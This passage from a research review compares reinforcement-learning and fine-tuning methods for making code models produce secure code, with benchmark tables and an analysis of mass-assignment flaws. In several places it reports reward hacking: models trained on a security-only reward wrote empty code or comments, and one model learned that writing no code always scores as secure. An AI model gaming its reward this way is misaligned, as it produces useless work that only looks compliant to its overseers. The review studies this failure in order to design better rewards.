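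Here q is 1 if static analysis finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise, f is the share of functional tests the program passes, and α sets their relative weight. A program that doesn't run scores −1. Training therefore favours programs that pass their tests and raise no warnings.

Their method, REAL, needs both reward terms. When the researchers rewarded q alone, the model learned to write empty code or comments. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of such methods, describes the same problem in PurpCode, another security-tuned model, which learned that writing no code always counts as "secure".

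Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, on 655 tasks covering 17 weaknesses and on a separate set of SQL injection tasks. At the two larger sizes, REAL did better than earlier methods on function and security combined. At the smallest size, training on safe solutions worked slightly better than REAL on the 17 weaknesses. According to the review, REAL's evaluation uses the same detectors as its reward, which may make its security gains look larger than they are.

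In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced the scanner with a model trained to judge whether code contains a given weakness. Their method, SecCoderX, uses 24,000 generated tasks covering 24 weaknesses. The tasks have no functional tests, so the reward is instead higher for code that stays close in length and structure to the model's answer before this training.

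The researchers compared it with SafeCoder and ProSec. These are the averages over two benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Version | Secure | Functionality score | Secure and functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

The last column includes partial credit for programs that pass some of their tests, so it isn't quite the correct-and-secure rate. One benchmark has no functional tests, and a language model scored functionality there. Wu and colleagues describe SecCoderX's improvement as about 10 per cent, a relative figure that corresponds to 3.4 points in absolute terms.

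The ProSec result in the table may be unfairly low, because Wu and colleagues trained that version on data made for a different model, CodeLlama. But CodeLlama's functionality score also fell after ProSec training, from 39.4 to 20.7 per cent. Its first-attempt score on HumanEval+, a set of ordinary programming problems, stayed at 26.0 per cent. This helps explain why ProSec's own paper reports no harm to the model's usefulness, since ordinary programming problems don't test whether security-sensitive code still works.

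### Rewards from executed attacks

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained the same models with three different security rewards. The first came from REAL's static analysis, the second from SecCodePRM, a model trained to score code security, and the third from their own system, FALCON, which runs attacks.

Before training, a language model writes a fixed set of attack scripts for each task. FALCON runs the scripts against each generated program and uses fixed rules to check the recorded behaviour for signs of a successful attack, such as a crash or a leaked secret. The security reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 otherwise. Functional tests determine the other half of the total reward.

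The table shows how often the generated code was both correct and secure on 164 tasks kept out of training. These results come from the benchmark's own tests, which none of the rewards used.

| Source of the security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Static analysis and learned model | 38.0% | 56.9% |
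| Executed attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Executed attacks and static analysis | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Executed attacks and learned model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every version improved on its own training reward. But with the smaller model, the static-analysis and learned rewards kept rising while results on the held-out tasks got worse.

Static analysis is a weak measure of code security partly because it misses so many vulnerabilities. Lunghi and colleagues found that scanners flagged only about 5 per cent of insecure programs on one benchmark, SecEvalPlus. A model can learn little from a reward that gives almost every program full marks. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) is an extreme case. Bandit found no issues in any program in the pilot evaluation, so every model received the full security score.

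### Training compared with prompting

*SecPI* reported almost no gain on BaxBench from a generic security reminder, but it also tested a more detailed prompt and a training method based on it. The researchers selected 1,327 ordinary coding problems where a vulnerability was possible. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, solve these problems with a prompt that told it to list the weaknesses that might apply, draft the code and revise it. They then trained other models on this reasoning and code with the security instructions removed from the prompt, and these models learned to do the analysis without being told to.

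Here are the correct-and-secure rates. The trained models received a plain prompt.

| Model | CWEval, plain prompt | CWEval, detailed prompt | CWEval, trained | BaxBench, detailed prompt | BaxBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 18.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 46.9% | 48.1% | 54.1% | 16.5% | 17.3% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 29.6% | 32.9% | 37.1% | 7.4% | 9.3% |
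| Llama 70B, distilled | 40.8% | 46.7% | 49.2% | 10.2% | 10.1% |

Training produced higher scores than the detailed prompt in seven of the eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 6.0 points. The paper's headline result is QwQ's 14-point gain on CWEval, but the detailed prompt alone produced a gain of 12.5 points. For the BaxBench runs, the researchers first trained every model on similar server tasks because the original models completed too few tasks to compare.

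The training also reduced the implied functional pass rate on CWEval by 5 to 13 points, depending on the model. QwQ's fell from about 84 to 71 per cent. On general programming problems, two models lost about seven points and two gained slightly.

Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) also compared training with prompts in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*. Their models completed ten partial programs, each designed around one weakness, in four languages. Training worked best. They reported about 80 per cent fewer vulnerabilities, but it is unclear whether that is relative to the untrained models or to the best prompt.

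This result is weak evidence of how a model would perform on new tasks, because the training examples were secure completions of the same ten programs used in the test. A model could succeed by memorizing them. The evaluation counted weaknesses but did not test whether the code worked. Mass assignment is not among the ten weaknesses, though missing authentication is.

### How close the training data come to mass assignment

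Researchers rarely look for mass assignment (CWE-915) in generated code. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026) reviews 21 studies of vulnerabilities in generated code and lists CWE-915 for only one of them.

Much of the training material also has little to do with web applications. *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (2024) used 4,900 vulnerability fixes, all in C or C++. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) evaluates its method mainly on the same two languages. The most common weaknesses in SecPI's training problems are uncontrolled recursion, path traversal and error messages that reveal information. SecPI's BaxBench evaluation includes incorrect authorization, but not CWE-915.

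Yao and colleagues and Le and colleagues both used more closely matched tasks from SecCodePLT, which also supplied the CWE-915 tasks in MT-Sec. But Le and colleagues report a single score across all weaknesses, so even a large change in mass assignment could go unnoticed.

More examples would be easy to generate. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) builds training data from the descriptions and code examples in MITRE's catalogue, and the same process could start from the CWE-915 entry. It is harder to write examples from which a model learns the right lesson.

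### Why a lesson about SQL may not transfer

The usual fix for SQL injection is the same in every application:

```python
# Vulnerable
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")

# Fixed
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

A model can learn this from the code alone. It doesn't need to know who the users are or what the application is for.

Now consider this schema:

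```python
class UserUpdate(BaseModel):
    name: str
    role: str
```

Code that accepts `role` from a form is unsafe when members edit their own profiles but correct for administrators, so a dataset that labels the code without specifying the task will be wrong in one of the two cases. Training on the label "vulnerable" could teach the model to leave `role` out of the administrators' form as well.

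Some of what a model learns about security seems to transfer between types of weakness. SecPI trained QwQ only on injection weaknesses, and the model also improved on memory safety. Training only on memory safety likewise improved its results on injection. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the reported share of all outputs that are both correct and secure is higher than the share of correct outputs that are secure, which is impossible. Injection and memory-safety weaknesses are also both largely flaws that a general rule can prevent.

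SecPI also found that training worked much less well when the stronger model's prompt named the exact weaknesses, because its reasoning then skipped the step of finding them. This suggests teaching models to do that step themselves. For mass assignment, that means deciding which fields each kind of user may change. A model that learned to do this would still have to guess about less obvious fields, such as `team_id`, unless the task or the existing code made clear who may change them.

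### A reward for leaving out `role`

The following argument is based on the published reward formulas, and none of the studies above tests it. In a hypothetical example, REAL's formula is used with α = 0.5, and the task is to let users edit their own names. The scanner flags a handler that copies the whole request but, like most scanners, it accepts any explicit schema. The exploit submits `"role": "admin"` and checks the stored record.

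| Handler | Functional tests passed | Reward with scanner | Reward with exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole body | All | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Schema declares `name` and `role` | All | 1 | 0.5 |
| Schema declares only `name` | All | 1 | 1 |
| Rejects every request | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training with the scanner moves the model away from the copy-all handler but doesn't favour one schema over the other. The training method that Le and colleagues use generates eight answers to each task and favours those that score above the group's average. If six answers declare `role` and two don't, the scanner gives all eight a score of 1, so the task provides no training signal. With the exploit, the average is 0.625. The two safe answers score above it and the other six below it, so training favours leaving out `role`.

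An exploit can reveal mass assignment of `role` only if whoever writes it knows that the field is privileged, because a successful change of role looks like any other update when the program runs. During training, FALCON treats a program as secure unless one of its fixed rules detects a violation. To detect this flaw, those rules would need to specify which changes the task forbids.

SecCoderX has a related limitation, because its judge receives the code and the name of a weakness but not the task. The code could still contain clues, such as a route called `/admin`, but the judge isn't given the sentence in the task that specifies who may edit what.

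Its preference for code of similar length could even discourage a fix. SecCoderX's full reward is:

r = m + v + l + v · l · (1 + s)

Here m is 1 for correct formatting, and v is 2 if the judge considers the code secure and 0 otherwise. The length score l is 1 if the program is between 30 per cent shorter and 50 per cent longer than the original, and −2 if it is longer than that. The structural similarity score s is between 0 and 1.

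Suppose the original handler has six lines and copies the whole request. Adding separate schemas for users and administrators takes four more lines, an increase of 67 per cent. Even if the judge correctly classifies the new version as secure, its reward is 1 + 2 − 2 − 4(1 + s), which is −3 at best, while the vulnerable original scores 2. In a longer program, the same four lines would fall within the limit.

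A better training set for mass assignment would include three things:

- An exploit for each privileged field, with a check of the stored record.
- Functional tests for legitimate changes, including an administrator changing a role. Otherwise the model could earn a high reward by never accepting `role` from anyone.
- Tasks in which the same field name has different rules. On a casting website, for instance, `role` could be the part an actor wants to play, which the actor should be able to edit.

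The last item matters because a model could otherwise learn a list of forbidden names instead of reading the task.

### Who can use these methods

Most of these methods require the model's weights, which the developers of closed models don't release. SVEN leaves the weights unchanged, but it needs access to the model's internal calculations to train and attach a prefix. For open models, the cost can be low. SecPI trained a 32-billion-parameter model for less than $100, including the cost of making the training data.

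Some companies let customers train a closed model through an online service without seeing its weights. Jahromi and colleagues used such services to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but they could not train GPT-5 because OpenAI did not offer that option at the time. A team that relies on a closed model therefore depends on its maker for the option to train it further and for whatever security training it has already had. The experiments with open models, none larger than 70 billion parameters, don't show how much a frontier model would gain from further training.

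Feedback from executed attacks can also improve a model's code without any training. Le and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini the details of each successful attack and let it revise its code over up to five rounds. Its correct-and-secure rate on CWEval rose from 61.3 to 86.6 per cent. That gain of 25.2 points compares with 6.7 points when the feedback came from CodeQL.

The gains were smaller when agents edited whole repositories. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks meeting the benchmark's security standard rose from 20.3 to 25.3 per cent, and the share meeting its functional standard rose from 68.8 to 71.0 per cent. In this setting, a language model also uses the task description to judge attacks that the fixed rules can't decide. If the description says that users may not change their own roles and an attack script submits `role`, the judge has enough information to recognise mass assignment.
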